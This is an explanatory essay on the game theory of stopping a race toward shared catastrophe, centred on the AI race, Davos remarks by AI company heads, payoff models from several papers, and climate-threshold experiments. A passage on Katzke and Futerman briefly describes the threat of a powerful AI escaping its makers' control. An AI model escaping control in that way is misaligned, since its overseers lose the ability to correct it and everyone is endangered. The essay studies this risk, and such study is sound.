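# Agreeing to stop a race that everyone can see ends in catastrophe

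## The race, the catastrophe and the joint halt

Rivals who develop the same technology often race: each advances as fast as it can, because falling behind would put it at a disadvantage. Some races risk a shared catastrophe, which ruins every player no matter who causes it. Rivals who see this danger have a reason to agree on a joint halt, in which all of them stop advancing. Researchers in game theory and arms control have long studied when rivals can reach such an agreement, and the race to build advanced artificial intelligence has made the question more urgent.

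In January 2026 the heads of two leading companies in that race, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke about it at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Both companies are working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can. In an interview, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. According to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, he replied, "I think so." He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

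The two men also shared a stage, on 20 January according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Hassabis thought human-level AI five to ten years away and Amodei thought it might take one or two. In the transcript from the World Economic Forum, Amodei says that he prefers Hassabis's timeline and wishes he had those years. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down. He answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. Amodei was speaking of a slower pace and Hassabis of a full pause, but both attached the same condition: the others must do it too. (By July, Semafor reported, Hassabis was proposing a standards body that might lead to a coordinated slowdown.)

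Stopping is hard even when everyone sees the danger and says they would rather stop. One explanation is that the executives do not mean it. Nonzero remarked that Hassabis's reply was easy to give, since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. But sincere players can also fail to stop. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from the Davos remarks and models two firms that may race towards a disaster even though both would suffer from it.

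### Players, payoffs and best replies

A player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, here a company or a government. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. That can include profit, security, survival and the welfare of strangers, since the theory doesn't require players to be selfish.

A best reply is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. A choice is dominant if it is a best reply to everything the others might do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the others. Nobody would have gained by unilaterally choosing a different move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* puts it, but the outcome can still be terrible for everyone.

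When two players can each halt or race, almost everything depends on two comparisons. The first is whether a player does better to halt or to race ahead alone if the rival halts. The second is whether the player does better to race or to halt and fall behind if the rival races. In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each pair belongs to the player choosing the row, and the second to the rival.

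In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice in both cases.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival halts | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Halt** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is dominant, so both players race and each gets 2, although a joint halt would have given each 3. Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who believes the rival's promise to halt can get 4 by racing and only 3 by halting. The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to present the game to psychologists.

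Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, reporting on Davos, applied the term to the executives' position. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of the game between the United States and China. In that version, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

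The stag hunt differs in one respect: when the rival halts, halting is now better than racing ahead alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival halts | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Halt** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither player has a dominant choice. The joint halt and the joint race are both equilibria, and both players prefer the halt. But a player who halts while the rival races gets the worst outcome. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, which raises a question of trust. Talk may help here, because a player who believes the rival's promise to halt wants to halt too.

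Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, the worst outcome is for both sides to race, worse even than falling behind.

| Chicken | Rival halts | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Halt** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player wants to do the opposite of the other. In either equilibrium one side races and the other gives way, and each player wants the other to be the one that gives way. The textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas* gives an everyday example, in which a busy parent hopes that someone else will bring the refreshments to a school party but would bring all of them rather than see the party cancelled. Players in this position try to appear unwilling to give way, and if neither does give way, the result is catastrophe.

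(In the remaining case halting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Players who understood their position would simply stop.)

A race resembles the game of chicken if the danger comes from haste. When one player gives way, a lone leader with time to be careful may be fairly safe, so giving way provides real protection. Amodei's warning at Davos was partly about haste, as he feared a race so fast "that there's no guardrails". Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm has gone. Under that assumption, a firm that stops while its rival continues loses ground and is no safer.

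The Davos remarks fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, but they do not settle which game the companies are playing. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause that everyone else was willing to join. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also say yes, because a joint halt is better for that player than a joint race. The same player could still plan to race once the others had stopped. The remarks do not show whether a company would stay halted if its rivals had stopped and could not see what it was doing.

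The answer may also change as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does as long as the risk is low relative to the profit from going further. Once the risk is high enough, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The same two firms can therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end in something like a stag hunt. The level of risk at which this happens depends on the exact payoffs.

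### Risk over time, and threats

The tables treat a race as a single choice, but real races take years, and the danger builds up along the way. Sometimes there is a threshold, a point in development beyond which the catastrophe occurs or becomes likely. If nobody knows where the threshold is, each further step carries some chance of crossing it.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is about 61 per cent over ten years and about 37 per cent over twenty.

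Discounting means giving less weight to a payoff the later it comes. A firm that earns 100 a year for ever and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values that income at 100 / 0.05, or 2,000. A hazard that would wipe out the income works like an addition to the discount rate. If a race that never ends imposes a hazard of 5 per cent a year, the same income is worth 100 / (0.05 + 0.05), or 1,000. Racing for ever would therefore have to double the firm's yearly income to match the value of a joint halt today.

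Impatience changes the calculation. At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the two values are 500 and 400, so an increase of 25 per cent is enough to make the race worthwhile. Two players with different discount rates can therefore agree exactly on the danger and still disagree about whether to stop.

A threat is credible if the player who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. "If you restart, we restart" is credible in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where the best reply to a player who races is to race too. It is not credible in chicken, where the best reply is to give way.

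### Whether a halt is possible, reachable and lasting

Arguments about stopping a race often run together three questions that have different answers.

Whether a joint halt is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. It is one in a single round of the stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or chicken, because in those games each player would gain by racing while the other halted.

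The players may not reach the joint halt, even when it is an equilibrium and both prefer it. Rivals who worry about a race are usually in one already, and in a stag hunt the joint race is also an equilibrium, because a player who stops alone drops from a payoff of 2 to 1. To end the race, someone has to stop first or all must stop together, and either way they need some reason to trust one another. Hassabis's remark that a pause is useless without the whole world is about this difficulty.

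A joint halt is stable if no player gains by restarting alone. Players must keep choosing to halt for months or years, while their laboratories remain ready to resume work. One of them may attempt a breakout, a secret restart. The payoffs may also shift if researchers find a way to make the technology less dangerous, because racing ahead alone can then become attractive again. Amodei's complaint about enforceable agreements applies mostly to this problem of keeping a halt stable.

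Repeated play can also help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. A halt that would collapse in a single round may then hold, provided that the players care enough about the future and can find out what the other side has done. But this depends on there being a later round, and punishment comes too late if a restart has already given one side a decisive lead or set off the catastrophe.

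### A danger that each sees and a danger that all know the others see

Suppose two companies have each run private tests and concluded that going further would probably be disastrous. They are in a stag hunt, but they may still race because neither knows what the other has found.

Company A's tests have come out badly, but A reasons that B may think the danger is small. In that case B will race whatever happens, and A's best reply is to race too. If A then learns, without B's knowledge, that B's tests also came out badly, B may still think A is unworried and race as a precaution, so racing is again A's best reply. Another private discovery would still leave doubt about what one company knows of the other's knowledge.

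Philosophers call a fact mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969).

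A public statement can do the same for rivals in a race, which is one reason to take the Davos session seriously. Amodei and Hassabis heard each other in front of an audience and a live stream, so neither can now suppose that the other has never thought about the danger. But the session only made it common knowledge that each man *said* he would like to go slower. Words alone cannot make it common knowledge whether either would hold back if it meant a real sacrifice.

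Fudenberg and Koh first assume it is common knowledge that both firms are rational, in the sense that each picks its best replies. Each firm also sees at once when the other stops. Later they allow for a rival that may be a "crazy type", one that never stops. Even a rational firm then has to consider whether its rival is rational, and whether the rival believes the firm is rational.

### Companies and states as players

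The same tables apply to companies and to countries. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players in their model could be nations such as the United States and China. In AI, both kinds of race are under way at once. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and he wrote in June 2026 that neither was regulated in any meaningful sense.

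The two cases differ most in enforcement. Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements beforehand. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes noncooperative games as those with no allowance for "an enforcement mechanism". Companies in one country live under a government that can fine them, inspect them or order them to stop. A large enough fine for racing ahead alone makes that outcome worse for the racer than the joint halt, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A still larger fine on anyone who races can make halting the dominant strategy. No authority has such power over the United States and China, so a halt between them has to be one that each side wants to keep, given what the other is doing.

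Amodei made a similar distinction at Davos. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to its adversaries, the contest would be "between me and Demis" rather than between America and China, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. That seems optimistic. The two men may trust each other, but they are not the only people building frontier AI in America, and competition law limits what rival firms may agree among themselves. A government's power to enforce a halt also helps little until the government is willing to use it.

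Neither man is quite the same as the company he speaks for. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shareholders may weigh profit and danger differently from Hassabis, and Anthropic also has investors. The problem is worse for states, whose leaders may promise a halt and then lose office before it ends. A rival deciding whether to stop has to judge what the company or country will do, and the speaker's sincerity is only part of the evidence.

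## How large the shared danger must be for stopping to pay

Ranking outcomes from 1 to 4 is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. To work out how dangerous a race has to be before one turns into the other, we need payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another, and a probability of catastrophe.

Suppose two players each choose once, at the same moment, whether to halt or race. A joint halt is worth 1 to each. Winning the race safely is worth W, which is more than 1, and losing it safely is worth L, which is less than 1. A catastrophe gives both players −C. If one player races alone, the catastrophe happens with probability p1, and otherwise that player wins. If both race, it happens with probability p2, and otherwise each wins half the time. The expected payoffs are:

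- Joint halt: 1
- Racing alone: (1 − p1)W − p1C
- Halting alone: (1 − p1)L − p1C
- Joint race: (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 − p2C

A player whose rival halts has to compare 1 with the payoff for racing alone. Halting is a best reply when 1 ≥ (1 − p1)W − p1C, which rearranges to

p1 ≥ (W − 1) / (W + C).

The right-hand side is the possible gain from racing alone, divided by the sum of that gain and the possible loss. If W = 3, L = 0 and C = 10, a player who breaks a joint halt can gain 2 (from 1 to 3) or lose 11 (from 1 to −10), so the cutoff is 2/13, or about 15.4 per cent. If the danger of a lone race is smaller than that, a player would resume racing even though the rival had stopped.

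If the rival races, a player must instead choose between halting alone and joining in. With L = 0, halting is better when p2 ≥ (W/2 + p1C) / (W/2 + C). For example, if a lone race carries a 20 per cent risk, a joint race must carry a risk of at least 30.4 per cent for halting to be better.

Using the same payoffs, small changes in the two probabilities produce all four games from the previous section:

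| Risk if one races / if both race | Joint halt | Racing alone | Joint race | Halting alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% / 15% | 1 | 1.7 | −0.225 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% / 30% | 1 | 1.7 | −1.95 | −1 | Chicken |
| 20% / 22% | 1 | 0.4 | −1.03 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| 20% / 40% | 1 | 0.4 | −3.1 | −2 | Halting is dominant |

In the last row a second racer doubles the danger, so a player does better to stay out even while the rival races.

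So a joint halt can hold only if racing alone is dangerous enough, but a player will halt alone only if a second racer would add enough danger. Even when a race is very likely to end in catastrophe, neither player may have a reason to stop first. If the risk is 90 per cent whether one player races or both do, a player whose rival is racing gets −9 by halting and −8.85 by joining.

The payoff for losing, L, does not affect the cutoff of 15.4 per cent, because the fear of losing is a reason to race against a rival who may be racing, not a reason to break a halt that the rival is really keeping. Yet arguments for racing tend to dwell on how terrible it would be to lose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently.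 Hunter Ash argued that a halt makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

The essay also responds to Ash's figure. It sets the value of a joint halt at 0, so the cutoff becomes W / (W + C), which is 50 per cent only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 per cent. One reader fairly objected that victory might be worth far more, at least to a leader who expects advanced AI to save him from ageing and death. Raising W from 3 to 11 in the worked example lifts the cutoff from 15 to 48 per cent.

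### If defeat is as bad as ruin

If a player regards ruin as no worse than defeat, C in the worked example is 0, the same as the payoff for losing. The cutoff then rises to 2/3, or 67 per cent, so the player would break a joint halt even at a 60 per cent risk of destroying everyone.

Accounts of races often assume that actors would rather risk catastrophe than lose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competitive pressure makes actors more willing to risk extinction than to accept defeat. Some formal work makes a milder assumption. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster, so ruin is never worse than getting nothing.

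*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) gives an example in which a halt can still hold. A player who builds AI loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose 10 units. If they survive, a lone builder takes 10 from the other. On average, building alone is then worth −1, building together −6, and holding back while the other builds −10. If neither builds, both get 0. Each player wants to do whatever the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. But a joint halt is an equilibrium here only if the chance of disaster is at least 45 per cent. That threshold is high because a player loses no more in the disaster than to a victorious rival.

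*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known case that the AI race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It responds to people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It grants two assumptions behind that view, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational actors who care above all about their own survival.

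Such a state might still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because building carries the smaller risk. But Katzke and Futerman treat the 20 per cent chance as fixed. If China holds back only as long as America does, that chance depends partly on what America chooses.

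Their case that both states would prefer a joint halt relies on three dangers:

- A state that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres, and the attack could grow into a war between nuclear powers.
- A race leaves little time to work out how to control the system. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it escaped control.
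- The few people in charge of such a system would gain enormous power over their own country, which could end its democracy.

War and loss of control both raise p1. The threat to democracy lowers W instead, because it falls mainly on the winner. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if these dangers are "non-negligible", each state will hold back as long as it believes the other will.

That does not hold in general, since a 10 per cent risk is hardly negligible and the worked example is still a prisoner's dilemma at that level. It is more convincing if, as Katzke and Futerman assume, states only want to survive, because such a state gains little more from winning than from a joint halt. If W is 1.1, the cutoff is about 9 per cent even when ruin is no worse than defeat. The result therefore depends largely on whether governments want to dominate or only to avoid being dominated. Katzke and Futerman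 themselves quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a government that shared that ambition would put W well above 1.

They also think that inspection does not have to be perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and being left behind 0. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and being left behind.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. If the payoffs were less lopsided, it would need to be far more confident.

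### Slower development in place of a halt

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, compare the danger with the prize more formally in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence. That country gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

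Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game has the structure of a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, joint caution is worth 60 to each country and accelerating alone is worth 80 − c, so joint caution is an equilibrium once c is above 20. Against a rival who accelerates, caution is worth 40 − c and acceleration is worth 60 − c. Acceleration is better by 20 however large c is, because the country bears c either way. So in this model, however great the danger, caution can be the best choice only if the rival is also cautious.

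That result comes from assuming that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. In the example, if a joint race added more than 20 to the cost, a country would do better to be cautious even if its rival accelerated.

Their baseline also differs from a halt, because somebody still builds the technology and the slower country still has to worry about coming second. The payoff for losing therefore affects their condition, through the gap A − B, though it had no effect on the cutoff for a true halt. If two rivals agree only to go more carefully, there is still a prize to win, and each can improve its odds by cheating a little. But such an agreement may be easier to accept, because neither has to give up the benefits of the technology.

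Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which each country chooses a pace and keeps to it. General intelligence has some chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent and c is only 10, which was too low to support joint caution in the single-round example. Joint caution is still an equilibrium if a country earns at least 1.1 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. That could happen if hurrying were expensive, but it looks less likely if faster development also brings better products to market sooner.

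### When one rival is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which starts ahead, that can each race for superintelligence or pause. If a state that raced gets there first, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. A state that paused can still get there first, but without that risk. A pause is therefore closer to RAND's baseline than to a true halt, because one state still wins.

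A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − w, where w is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, w is 1 and the loser gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues then ask how bad a catastrophe has to be, measured against the value of a safe win, before pausing is the best reply. If the rival pauses, the cutoff is

(w / r)(1 − e^(−b))q − 1,

and if the rival races, it is

((1 − r)w / r)(e^b − 1)q − 1.

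Here r is the 15 per cent risk, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and b measures how much racing improves a player's odds of winning. The value of b is r divided by σ, where σ measures uncertainty about who will win.

For equal rivals, with w = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival who has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The two cutoffs are then about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race (Roussel and colleagues' "world of preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt (the "world of trust"). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does ("safe harmony").

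In the fourth world, subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses while the other keeps racing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It has much to lose and little need to hurry, so it pauses whatever its rival does once the shared danger passes about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until the danger reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

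The gap between the leader and the laggard raises the level of shared danger at which a joint pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 3.6. Above 3.6, however, the leader is certain to pause and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, so they no longer need to trust each other. Equal rivals don't reach that point until the danger is 8.9.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, and those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. The opponent's previous move best predicted an unsafe choice. Unsafe play continued even when the risk of disaster was high. However, participants in a laboratory game are very different from governments, and they had no catastrophe to fear outside the game.

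A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier. If w falls from 1 to 0.7, the cutoffs for equal rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate the prize, since the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and underestimate the risks. Uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because extra speed is worth less when nobody can be sure that it will decide the outcome. Doubling σ to 0.2 brings the cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2.

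Roussel and colleagues assume that r is 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those respondents were judging advanced AI in general, whereas r is meant to be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. In the model, r also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. If r were 5 per cent, the cost needed for a joint pause between equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. If the risk fell to 5 per cent but the speed gained stayed the same, it would rise to 6.8. People who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore also need to ask how much speed a state gains by taking it.

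In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see losing control as more harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. They add that states have not necessarily crossed the threshold, and that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worthwhile. That seems right. Letters and declarations show that people are worried, but the model depends on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against a victory, and almost nobody has measured that.

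### The suicide region

All these models agree that a big enough shared danger makes a joint halt, or at least joint caution, an equilibrium. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the danger makes no difference to the race. Two players are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and has a value of V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

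- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds its fire can expect to survive.

Leading is worth more than zero only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between this threshold and the lower one the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger D raises the upper threshold but does not change the lower one, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

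For example, if π = 0.8, I = 8, D = 100 and S = 0, the suicide region runs from V = 10 to V = 35. At V = 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so anyone who thinks the rival is about to deploy will try to deploy first.

But the follower's −20 is the payoff for waiting while the rival deploys. If the rival waits too, both get 0, which is better than the −12 from deploying alone. Suppose that when both rush to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and so expects −16. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, in which both sides halting is an equilibrium.

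The same holds everywhere in the suicide region. Part of Tan's definition of the region is that leading is worth less than zero, which is a player's payoff if nobody deploys. So the cancellation correctly explains why a player races against a rival who is racing. The same effect made c irrelevant in RAND's model once the other country had accelerated. But the cancellation does not show that a player would break a joint halt.

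Tan states the assumption openly, explaining in a discussion of RAND's model that the new model covers a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be far from deployment, a player would go back to weighing the real consequences and choose safety. (If it showed that the rival was close, a laggard might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.) That concession is hard to reconcile with Tan's claim that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each player's expectation of the other has to change, but the payoffs can stay the same, although a bare promise may well be too weak to change that expectation.

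A worse catastrophe enlarges the region, which can make a joint halt possible where it was not before. At D = 100 and V = 40, just above the region, a lone deployer expects to gain 4 and a joint race brings each player −8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If D rises to 150, the lone deployer expects to lose 6 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would do little to slow the race. That may be true of rivals who still expect each other to race, but the same event could make an agreement between them worth keeping.

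Tan sees the acceleration of AI development in America and China in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the model. It is, but it would also fit a prisoner's dilemma, or a stag hunt in which neither side trusted the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly distinguishes the fact that people are racing from the claim that racing is in their interest. Several cities could race to haul wooden horses through their gates, for example, even though doing so was a mistake for each of them.

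The incentive to race can be stronger if each player believes its own system would be safer than the other's, because leading would also keep a rival it considers less careful from deploying. Tan calls this added incentive the saviour premium. With D at 100, a player who puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and the rival's at 60 per cent gains an extra 20 from going first. In this case, a larger catastrophe does speed up the race. But the premium arises only if the rival would otherwise deploy, so it does not affect the case for keeping a joint halt.

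Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One would require a developer to deposit money before deployment and lose it for deploying without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to fully align private incentives with the interests of both players, and Tan admits nobody could pay that if D is the cost of global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 42 per cent of the value would have the same effect.

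Safety research can also undo a joint halt. In the example with V = 20 and D = 100, deploying alone has a negative payoff when π is below 0.9. Above 0.9, a player gains by deploying even if the rival holds back, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of ruin at that threshold is still one in ten.

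## When the location of the threshold is uncertain

The calculations so far assumed a known risk for each choice. But in many races, the players suspect there is a threshold and cannot tell how far away it is. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) works out how this uncertainty affects an agreement. The players are countries deciding how much to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Restraint means cutting more, and catastrophe strikes if the total cut falls short of the threshold.

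### The last unit of restraint

In one of Barrett's examples, 20 identical countries must together cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them X. Each unit that any country cuts also slows gradual climate change, which is worth 1 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

Suppose every country is cutting 30 units, at a cost of 450 each. A country that cared only about gradual climate change would cheat by cutting a single unit, at a cost of 0.5. It would save 449.5 and lose 29 in ordinary benefits, a net gain of 420.5. But the total would fall to 571, which would cause the catastrophe. Cutting even one unit less than 30 would also cause it, so no country gains by cheating as long as X, its loss from the catastrophe, is at least 420.5.

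This is a stag hunt. Doing almost nothing is also an equilibrium, because a country can't afford to reach 600 on its own. A treaty only has to assure each country that the others will do their share. If X is between 50 and 420.5, the countries would still be better off avoiding the catastrophe together, but each would gain by cheating, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 550 and 650. To be completely safe, the countries must cut 650 units, or 32.5 each. A country that cuts one unit less now raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point instead of making it certain, so its expected loss is X/100. The last unit costs about 32.5 and brings an ordinary benefit of 1, so the country will cut it only if X/100 is at least 31.5. X must therefore be at least 3,150, whereas 421 was enough before.

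For the countries as a group, however, ruling out the catastrophe is worthwhile once X reaches 78, because each unit protects all 20 of them.

| Where the threshold may lie | X at which the group should rule out catastrophe | X at which no country gains by cutting less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

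(The last column follows from Barrett's formula for a country's best reply. His own table has higher figures, such as 8,703 for the range from 590 to 610, which that formula does not support. His table also gives 113 for the group in the last row, but at that level his formula for the group favours cutting about 626 units and accepting some risk.)

Over the widest range, uncertainty about the threshold's location triples the figure for the group but multiplies it by 16 for a single country, so each country has a much weaker reason to do its part. Barrett concludes that this uncertainty can make countries want to cut more but actually cut less.

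Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe has no such effect. If X is equally likely to be 400 or 1,200, a country that goes by averages treats it as 800, and if the threshold is known, the country's last unit is still decisive. This result depends on X having a limit. Barrett discusses the economist Martin Weitzman, whose "dismal theorem" allows for losses so extreme that any reduction in their probability is worth any price. Countries that saw the risk this way would cut as much as they could even if no others joined them.

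### The experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a non-binding target for the group and made non-binding pledges of their own. The instructions did not mention climate change.

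Ten groups knew they each needed 150 chips, or 15 per student. Eight succeeded, and in each of the other two a single student gave far less than promised. In another ten groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded.

For a third set of groups, the loss was €15, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Including the 5-cent return, a €1 chip was worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group. The groups bought 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten made disaster certain, and the tenth still faced a 93 per cent risk. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven groups made disaster certain and the other three faced a risk of at least 80 per cent. A computerised wheel then picked the threshold, and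 none of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided disaster.

The students' pledges also became less reliable. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when they did not know it and the loss was fixed, 82 per cent gave less. These students also proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold, and said in a questionnaire that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute.

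Communication seems to help when the threshold is known. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which players could not talk to each other, and only five of ten groups avoided a known threshold.

In the chip game, a player who expects the others to do their share buys the last €1 chip if the €15 loss, divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds, is more than the 95 cents the chip really costs. The range must therefore be narrower than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each.

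| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
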